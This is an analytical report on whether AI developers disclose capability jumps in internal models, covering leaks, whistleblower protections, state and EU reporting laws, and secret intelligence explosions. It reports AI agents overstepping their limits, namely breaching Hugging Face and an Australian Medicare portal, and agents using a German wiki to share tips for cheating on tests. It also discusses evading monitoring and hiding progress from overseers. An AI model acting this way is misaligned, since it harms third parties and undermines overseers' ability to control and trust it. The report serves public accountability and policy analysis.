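On 24 November 2026, Mills reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said staff found the newest models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some employees feared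 that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In their replies, neither disputed that the companies had much stronger models than the public did.

Mills named none of the insiders, published no test results or internal documents, and didn't say how far ahead the models were or how many employees held each view. According to the companies' own figures, each company's best unreleased model was about two months ahead of its products at the recent pace of progress. That can be a large difference when progress is fast, but someone who read only that the models were "far more powerful" might have imagined a much longer lead. The figures don't cover the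 debate among staff, so outsiders depend on the leak for that.

### The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki

Security incidents have also revealed unreleased models. In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused it during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). TechNews' *Hugging Face 遭攻擊還原真相，竟是 OpenAI 模型闖禍* (2026) noted that the admission drew attention to a model OpenAI had not yet unveiled. OpenAI could not have kept the breach itself secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it.

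What the US government knew is less clear. The National (2026) asked the FBI two days later whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI lost some secrecy through the accident and, Axios reported, also slowed its most advanced training to improve security.

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident from the same period. Its agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests. Reuters revealed this on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), drawing on outside research and two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters' reporting as summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and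 promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers did not intend, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web accepts that the episode fits poorly into existing categories, since it did no obvious harm. But employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that none of its lawyers had done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), which leaves open whether executives had. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that after the Hugging Face breach he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer.

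### Ninety-six days in Australia

In June an agent running on an internal-only OpenAI model breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out, in chronological order, emails tabled in parliament that show how long it took for news of the breach to be passed on.

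| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations | 96 |

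Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) says that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. OpenAI may not have known about it for more than half of that time. It found the incident while searching billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. It then waited about four weeks before emailing Australia at an address meant for public tips, where nobody noticed the message for a day and a half, and the government was responsible for the remaining delay.

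Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI was willing to disclose bad news that the victim had missed. However, OpenAI sent the email six days after the Reuters report on the wiki, when it had new reason to fear that other incidents would come out. The timeline doesn't show whether the report affected when OpenAI sent the email.

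OpenAI now promises to tell affected parties about a breach immediately, even with only partial information. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Anthropic told the same inquiry it would report such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic said it had found no similar breaches of Australian government systems, so the inquiry could not check that promise against the company's past conduct there.

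OpenAI disclosed six more of these cases on 16 September, when it also began a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed another four in October, including two that it rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These delays matter for capability jumps because a developer can't disclose an ability it hasn't noticed. A model may show a new ability in one of billions of test runs weeks before any employee reads the record. Once staff know, OpenAI's cases suggest that the public hears sooner if someone else already knows part of what happened. But three incidents at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, especially as OpenAI was handling all of them at about the same time.

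### When to believe a warning

Claims of frightening breakthroughs are common in AI, and employees who make them can be sincere but wrong. In 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, but Google and most outside experts rejected the claim. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. There was an advance behind the story, since the project, Q*, led to OpenAI's o1 model. But at the time the model was solving math at a schoolchild's level, and other reporting disputed that the board had received the letter.

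The value of a warning depends heavily on how often people give similar warnings when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer has made a very large jump this month. Staff would warn the public 60% of the time if it had, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. After a warning, the chance of a jump is:

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 11%

If the warning contains details that every true warning would have but only 10% of false alarms would, the chance that it is true rises to 55%. Two independent vague warnings would raise the chance to 42%, but it would stay at 11% if the second person had only heard the story from the first. More than two dozen sources are therefore weaker evidence if most of them are repeating the same conversations inside two companies.

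The wiki story was easy to believe because public evidence supported what insiders said. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. An employee warning about a capability jump could similarly give the date of a test, its exact score and the names of people who could confirm it. Direct involvement also helps, because someone who ran the test knows more than someone who saw excited messages about it.

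Outsiders also consider what a person risks by giving a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. That made it hard to dismiss his warnings as advertising, but it showed only that he believed them. By contrast, employees who own shares may gain if people think their company's unreleased models are extraordinary. The people who spoke to Mills made a claim less helpful to shareholders, because a model too dangerous to release can't bring in much revenue.

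### What keeps employees quiet

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how contracts and money discourage staff from speaking. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's shares after press coverage, but other employees could not have counted on the same outcome. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

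Employees can also lose their jobs, and the reason is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Whatever the truth, other staff may conclude that raising concerns is risky.

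Loyalty can deter employees from leaking as strongly as fear does. Many people join a developer because they think it is more careful than its rivals, and a leak might help those rivals catch up. They may also trust colleagues to handle a dangerous model better than politicians would. An employee who doubts one decision may still think public trouble for the company would make the world less safe.

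If a model's result on one of the government's classified hacking tests were itself classified, an employee who gave it to a journalist could go to prison. Federal law gives some people with access to classified material protected ways to report wrongdoing to inspectors general and congressional committees, but the public may never learn of those reports.

### Whistleblower protections and their limits

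California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish covered employees for reporting certain concerns or to use contracts to stop them from doing so. The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

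California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces how late amendments narrowed eligibility. A researcher who trains a model may be the first to see a capability jump but fall outside the definition. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to journalists. California has broader protections for employees who report violations of law, but fast progress alone is not a violation.

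Federal securities law covers more people. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November. Anyone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. SEC rules also forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations. These rules would help an employee who knew that executives had misled investors about a capability jump, but would help much less if the executives had said nothing, which is usually legal.

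Congress could close some of these gaps, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the main bills on frontier AI were still proposals on 4 December. In the case of a capability jump, the most useful protection would cover any employee who reports a serious danger to a regulator, even if nobody has broken the law.

### How the risk of a leak affects the choice to announce

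A leak gives a developer a reason to announce first only if being exposed is worse than announcing voluntarily. In the earlier example with a high disclosure cost, a developer worth 95 kept 35 if it disclosed and got 44 if it stayed silent. Suppose a leak would impose the same disclosure cost, plus an extra loss, r, for having concealed the news. If the probability of a leak is p, announcing is better when:

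35 > (1 − p) × 44 + p × (35 − r)

This simplifies to p > 9 / (9 + r). If r is zero, the developer should stay silent however likely a leak is, because the worst outcome is the 35 it would have had anyway. If r is 10, it should announce once the chance of a leak exceeds 47%, and if r is 30, once it exceeds 23%.

If large jumps often leaked, investors would take continued silence as a sign that there was no jump, and would pay less than 44 for a silent developer. Silence would then be less attractive to a developer that did have a jump.

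Real leaks have differed in how much extra harm they did. The accidental exposure of Mythos gave Anthropic's rivals 12 days' warning but did the company little visible damage. OpenAI's delay in Australia led to a public apology, a parliamentary hearing and more pressure for compulsory reporting. Much of the anger was about the breach itself, so the penalty for hiding a harmless advance would probably be smaller. When news leaks, a developer also loses control of how and when it is explained, which can matter even if nobody blames the developer for keeping quiet.

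The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the time they have to talk. Suppose each employee who knows has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the news in any month, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of a leak is 45% after six months and about 50% after seven. With 50 people, it is only 3% after six months. A developer worried about leaks can therefore share the news with fewer employees rather than disclose it publicly.

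A model does less for research if most researchers can't use it, although automation may reduce how many people need access. Restricting access could also keep safety staff from learning about dangers they are supposed to assess. Stronger whistleblower protection might push a nervous developer to restrict access unless the law also guaranteed those staff access to its best models.

A developer faces less pressure from a leak that nobody can confirm. It can decline to comment and let the claim be overlooked among all the others, especially if the source has no documents. Protecting employees who give evidence to a regulator would make that harder, because the regulator could demand the test results and check whether the warning was true.

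## Laws that require reports on internal models

California makes large AI developers report to a state office on the dangers of models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's rules cover the most capable models but mostly take effect when a developer puts one on sale. These laws concern the risk of serious harm, not how fast a developer is progressing, so a developer whose research had suddenly doubled in speed could obey all of them without telling the public.

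### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which implies that a model can advance the frontier and still fall outside the law.

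Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Faster research counts as a catastrophic risk only if the company thinks it makes one of these outcomes more likely.

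A company can't easily avoid the reporting duty by making no assessments. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use and how it reviews those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. But the company writes the framework and chooses which tests to include, so it still has an incentive not to measure.

Developers must publish the framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report on that model. Release includes giving a model to any outside party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. A developer can therefore give a model to thousands of its own staff without publishing a report. The summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

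SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. As in securities law, a developer is safer saying nothing about an unreleased model than giving false reassurance. The ban might not cover statements about the pace of progress, such as the one METR disputed from Anthropic's August report.

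Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these provisions. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's version is stricter in several ways. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must also register with that office, though registration identifies only the developers and not their models. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

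New York's law also allows its office to pass the summaries to other government bodies. The equivalent clause in California's law mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. Federal officials may therefore be more likely to learn of a dangerous internal model from New York than from California, where most of the leading developers are based.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

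The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code, which covers models posing "systemic risk" in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026.

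A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers what the model can do, why its risks are acceptable and how the developer has used it to build or test other models. It also outlines how the developer will use AI to improve the model over the next six months, and how the developer's more advanced models may differ from its current ones. Of the three, this requirement comes closest to covering AI research acceleration, but it applies to models that a developer puts on the market.

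| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Putting a model on the market |
| How often | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | At release, then usually every six months for the most capable models on sale |
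| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Whether the public sees it | No | No | Not in full |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | The same | Misleading answers to the Commission can bring a fine |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

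The European fines come from the AI Act, since the code is voluntary. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Neither California nor the Commission seems to have publicly penalised a developer over a report on an internal model.

The incident rules would not reveal a capability jump unless something went wrong, and California defines an incident narrowly. Its definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have qualified.

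### A doubling of research speed in March

Suppose that on 10 March 2027 a developer finds that a new internal model has doubled the speed of the developer's research. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and staff in California and New York use it. The developer does not plan to release it. The developer sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter. It has also signed the EU code, sells an older model in Europe, and last updated that model's Model Report on 15 January.

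| Who hears | What they get | By when |
|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of any new assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | 31 March if the assessment is ready, otherwise 30 June |
| New York | The same | The same |
| EU AI Office | An updated report on the older model, including plans to develop it with the help of AI | 15 July, if the older model has changed |
| The public | Nothing about the new model | No deadline |

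None of these documents has to mention a doubling in the speed of progress. METR agreed in November 2026 that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought the speed of progress had probably doubled. A developer in the same position could send both states an accurate summary of catastrophic risk without mentioning the doubling. But if its assessment assumed that research was slow, the omission could make the summary misleading and therefore illegal.

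The AI Office might hear sooner through an update to the developer's safety framework. A signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. A doubling in research speed would probably bring that date closer. The developer has to reassess the framework if it has reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate, and must send any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. But the developer decides whether it has those grounds, and can otherwise wait up to a year between assessments.

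The state laws require a developer to publish any material change to its framework on its website within 30 days, with a justification. The public might then learn of new rules for models that do research, but not why the company wrote them. If the doubling had happened in March 2026, New York would have received no report, because its law was not yet in force.

### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, traces weaknesses like these to an assumption borrowed from product law, that a company finishes developing a product before selling it. Regulators therefore attach most duties to the sale. But a model that helps build its successor is in development and in use at the same time. Kwon and Casper find three resulting gaps: unclear scope, static compliance and information asymmetry.

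The American laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so their scope is unclear. A company could reasonably measure extent by the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much staff depend on it. The date on which a trial becomes extensive use would differ with each measure.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model together with the software needed to use it. It covers a developer that puts a system into service for its "own use in the Union", but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that internal use is covered unless a narrow exception for scientific research applies.

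The best support for this view is recital 97 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under the recital, if a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as on the market. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk should always be covered. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same interpretation. If this interpretation is right, the developer in the example might have to send the AI Office a full report on its new model as soon as staff began relying on it.

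A developer could point out that recitals guide courts but are not binding. The same recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and a model that does AI research could seem to fit that description. Kwon and Casper argue that commercial model-building is not the kind of science the research exception protects, but Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. A developer could also try to stay outside the Act by keeping the model away from its European offices.

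A required assessment describes a model on one day, but staff keep changing the model afterward. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further, connects to more tools and gives new work throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, the company has nothing to disclose before its next regular report. To avoid this, the EU code requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material.

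Officials know only what the company tells them. A regulator usually has to show that a company or model falls under the law before it can demand documents, but the company holds the evidence. The state summaries also leave out the test results they are based on, so officials can't check their accuracy. Kwon and Casper contrast this reliance on companies with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before a trial begins.

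During 2026, outsiders learned about internal models from security breaches, leaks, a share prospectus and published loss curves, so Kwon and Casper go too far in claiming that such models give off no outside signals. But regulators couldn't count on any of these sources, and most revealed little about research speed. Kwon and Casper also describe California's reports as quarterly without mentioning that developers may set another schedule, so the reporting gap in California is somewhat wider than they suggest.

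One proposed remedy is to base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. Another is to apply duties once the total computing power used to run a model internally passes a set limit. The first fits the danger better, but officials would have to trust the company's description. The second is easier to check and would probably cover a model doing much of a company's research, but it would also cover one doing harmless office work.

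Kwon and Casper also suggest fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal models, and a ban on releases until a developer shows that its internal use complies. The ban would be a strong threat to a company about to launch a product, but would have little effect on one that wanted to keep its best model to itself.

### A public summary and a private report

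Stricter duties compel reluctant developers to report. Charnock and colleagues instead try to make developers less reluctant by separating the information the public needs from the information rivals could use. They list questions in four categories for developers to answer.

| Category | Example of what a developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from those on sale | Outsiders can spot a jump | Rivals learn the developer's plans and may speed up |
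| Use | How long models work without a person steering them | Outsiders can judge how bad an accident could be | Rivals copy the developer's way of working, and regulators may object |
| Safety measures | How staff monitor the models and have tried to defeat that monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Who may use the models and which uses are forbidden | Outsiders can see whether a few people control a powerful model | Staff may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

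The developer would write both a public summary and a confidential report. This would let it, for example, tell regulators and auditors immediately which public models an internal model is related to, and tell everyone else later. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of models changed significantly. In the March example, the public summary would be due soon after 10 March.

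In the economic model with a flat disclosure cost, halving the cost from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold for disclosure from 20 to 10, so more developers disclose. A private channel could have this effect if developers kept quiet because they feared rivals. It would reassure a developer that mainly fears the government less, because regulators would get the most detailed version of the report. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. They think developers still gain from finding problems early, and cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

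Since answering every question would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues pick four to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures protect internal use
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the question about capabilities would directly reveal a jump, and a developer could answer it in general terms. No question on the full list covers how much the models speed up research, so a developer would have to say that its models do AI research, but not that they had doubled its pace. Adding a question about the speedup would fix this, though developers disagree about how to measure research speed, and an honest answer could prompt rivals to automate more of their own work.

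"Significant change" also needs a definition. Charnock and colleagues suggest tying it to the safety case, the developer's written argument that its use of a model is safe. The developer would report again whenever new facts undermined that argument, giving more detail the more the risk had grown. This would spare officials many nearly identical reports. But a developer that made such a discovery would have to report it immediately, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies might rush the reports or file poor ones.

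They also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. But the record helps only if someone eventually learns the facts and can check it against them, which might never happen if the developer never releases the model and has no leaks or accidents.

### Letting evaluators inform the public

In January 2025, METR argued that testing a model just before release is too late, since someone could steal or misuse it while only staff have access. It wanted developers to test models earlier and disclose more about what unreleased ones can do. METR has since examined companies from the inside and published its own conclusions. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

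A developer that gives evaluators access on these terms, as Anthropic did in METR's study, no longer chooses which conclusion the public hears. Joint assessments also put some pressure on each company to take part, since people would notice if it didn't.

The developer makes the most important choice when it decides whether to let the evaluator in. A company that expected an embarrassing or commercially valuable finding could refuse, or delay access until its lead had grown. A law could remove that choice by requiring access at regular intervals. It would also have to protect evaluators from losing work after an unwelcome conclusion, and ensure they have enough staff to keep up, since METR took eleven weeks to study one company, Anthropic.

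### Three bills in Congress

The three main bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe are still proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Unlike Executive Order 14409, which relies on voluntary testing, they would give officials powers that don't depend on a developer's consent. The bills differ in how they would affect companies that want to keep a model internal.

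Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would therefore have less to fear from telling the regulator about a capability jump, since the jump would not break a fixed rule. But the developer might also have little idea what would make the government act. A power to block models without a clear standard could discourage disclosure as much as the unexplained export controls of June 2026.

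Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would learn a great deal about models intended for release. But approval takes time and can be denied, so the requirement makes release less attractive relative to internal use and could widen the capability gap between internal and released models. Kwon and Casper found a similar weakness in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its main penalty would be a ban on release, which doesn't affect a model used only internally.

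The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Because they would work there every day, they could notice if research doubled in speed without waiting for the company's summary. Of the three, this draft would do the most to take the decision to disclose away from the developer.

The same draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That gives a developer a strong reason to make its progress look slower to the evaluators, for example by doing important work out of their sight. Developers would also worry that secrets might leak when evaluators left for other jobs. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer moving at twice its old speed would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in three years.

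The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability encourages developers to be careful, but it rarely encourages them to be open about a model's capabilities, because an internal document describing those capabilities could become evidence in court. None of the three bills would guarantee that the public heard of a capability jump unless the regulator published what it learned.

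### Serving internal models to rivals

Internal model transparency would go further than any of these by requiring developers to share access to their models rather than report on them. A developer would have to offer a model to researchers at competing companies as soon as it started using the model internally. Those researchers would then learn of a capability jump by using the model.

The proposal aims to make secret research models less valuable. Suppose one company leads in programming and another in science. Today the first can use its programming model to build a better science model and overtake the second. Under the proposal, the second could use the same programming model and combine it with its own scientific data, so the first would have paid for a tool that helped its rival just as much. Each company would have less reason to build models that mainly speed up AI research, and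 more reason to invest in things it didn't have to share.

A law requiring developers to give competitors access to the models their own staff use would remove much of the reason for concealment. A developer loses little by announcing a model that its competitors already use. Rivals' safety teams could also test the model and would have an incentive to publicise its faults. They might, for instance, have noticed the hacking behaviour of OpenAI's internal models before the Hugging Face breach. A regulator would only have to check whether competitors could use the same version as the company's staff, not judge whether the model was dangerous.

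Even that would be difficult to check. A developer could serve a slower or weakened version, charge a prohibitive price, or claim that a model was still in testing and not yet in use. To judge that last claim, officials would again face the problem of defining internal use. They would also have to decide which companies counted as competitors, and the ones they left out would fall further behind.

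The proposal could speed up AI progress overall, at least for a while, because companies that had fallen behind would get the leader's best research tool. More companies would then be near the frontier, making it harder for them to agree to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams also take the greatest risks when the race is close. A developer would still want strong programming models, because customers pay for them.

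Another objection is security, since every company with access is another place where a spy could misuse the model or collect its answers to train a copy. If only American companies had to share, Chinese developers could keep automating their research in secret while the leading American company gave up its advantage over domestic competitors. An agreement between the two countries could cover developers in both, and checking that a model was available to foreign researchers would be easier than inspecting data centres. But each government would have to give its main rival access to models it might consider too dangerous to export.

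## Could an intelligence explosion be kept secret?

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. Two posts from 2025 consider whether a developer could keep one secret from the public. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* concludes that this is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". In the AI Futures Project post on training AGI in secret, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this will happen by default, at least for some months.

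Between them, the posts make five claims:

1. Once models can do AI research, a developer gains more by using its best model than by selling it.
2. AI workers replace many of the people who would otherwise have to know.
3. Weaker products, private investors or the government can pay the bills.
4. The developer's leaders fear that publicity would bring tougher competition, a public backlash or a shutdown.
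5. Senior officials help to keep the secret.

The fifth claim is mainly Kokotajlo's. Each has a serious objection, and events in 2026 have strengthened some of the objections and weakened others.

### Why a developer might want secrecy

OpenAI said in 2023 that it might one day stop releasing its best models. *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes Sam Altman's statement that the company would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. One of the harms he listed was speeding up an unsafe race. Altman was writing about safety, but a developer could give the same reason for withholding a model while using it to get ahead.

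A developer that doubles its pace while its rivals don't gains an extra month of progress every month, so after half a year it is six months further ahead. It may be willing to withhold its model and lose some customers for that lead. If its rivals have also doubled their pace, withholding the model gives it no further lead, and customers can buy an equally good model elsewhere.

Competition therefore makes secrecy less attractive. One reader of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raised a similar objection: the reader expected cheap models to do much of the work of expensive ones, which would make each further gain in intelligence less valuable. The author replied that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at once, and that the argument doesn't require there to be only one. Secrecy would still be possible with three companies, but each would have less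 to gain from it than one company with a clear lead.

Fear of government intervention is another motive for secrecy. A developer's leaders may expect officials to slow the company down if the public panics about lost jobs or catastrophe. They may also fear nationalisation, because a government with very powerful AI would be hard to resist. The export controls of June 2026 made such fears more reasonable, although the controls followed a model's release rather than a report of fast internal progress.

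### Whether AI workers keep secrets better than people

The usual objection to a secret intelligence explosion is that hundreds of employees would know and some would talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* addresses this with a thought experiment about a researcher on a secret North Korean weapons project. The researcher cannot leave the site, takes frequent lie-detector tests and suspects that the managers invent news about other teams. Few employers could impose these conditions on people, who would work badly under them. Similar measures are easy to apply to AI workers. A company can record everything an AI worker reads and writes, question it as often as it likes and erase its memory.

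A small group of scientists at an AI company could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move junior researchers to other teams, since a wave of dismissals might attract attention. It could also use AI to watch staff computers for attempts to leak, and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. It could give AI assistants access to more information than the employees they help, so that employees could do useful work without learning how capable the newest models were.

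Kokotajlo makes the same point by comparing AI research done mostly by AI with Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that became public in 2018. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. The AI research would need fewer people than either project.

The chance of a leak depends on how alarmed insiders are as well as how many there are. The earlier calculation gave a 3% chance that at least one of 50 insiders would talk within six months. If the news frightened them enough to make each one ten times as likely to talk, the chance would be 26%. News of an intelligence explosion might frighten them that much.

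AI workers have also been worse at keeping secrets than the thought experiment assumes. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left thousands of edits on a German wiki, and its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to acknowledge the models. A company can't erase the records an agent leaves on other people's computers, even if it erases the agent's memory. Thousands of agents with internet access could expose a project even if every employee was willing to keep it secret. Cutting off their access would reduce the risk but probably make them less useful.

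An employee who did speak out might struggle to be believed. The author expects people to dismiss a claim that AI is massively speeding up research as hype, but is more hopeful that they would believe a claim that it has already caused harm. One reader worried that a company could spread false rumours of breakthroughs until people ignored true ones. Another suggested that a whistleblower bring records of the model doing research alone, or a large set of internal messages. The author later became somewhat more optimistic that whistleblowers could make a convincing case.

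### Money, talent and customers

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a plausible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. These figures come from a rough extrapolation of training costs. The paper argues that private money can pay for a project this large, since energy companies funded the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia themselves and OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

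By October 2026 Anthropic held $131 billion, more than the top of that main estimate. The need for capital is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2025, at least for a secret lasting a few months. It is still a good objection to a secret lasting years, because Anthropic's spending commitments are several times its cash.

A developer could keep some income by selling weaker models, giving a few businesses private access to a strong one, or competing with businesses directly. The author suggests quantitative finance, where a few people earn a great deal from intellectual work. Some investors will also fund a company without a product. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without releasing a model.

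Well-known products help companies hire, since people may not think to apply to a company they never hear about. This help with hiring matters most at the beginning, when a developer still needs human researchers to build AI that can replace them, and less if AI can do the work of new recruits.

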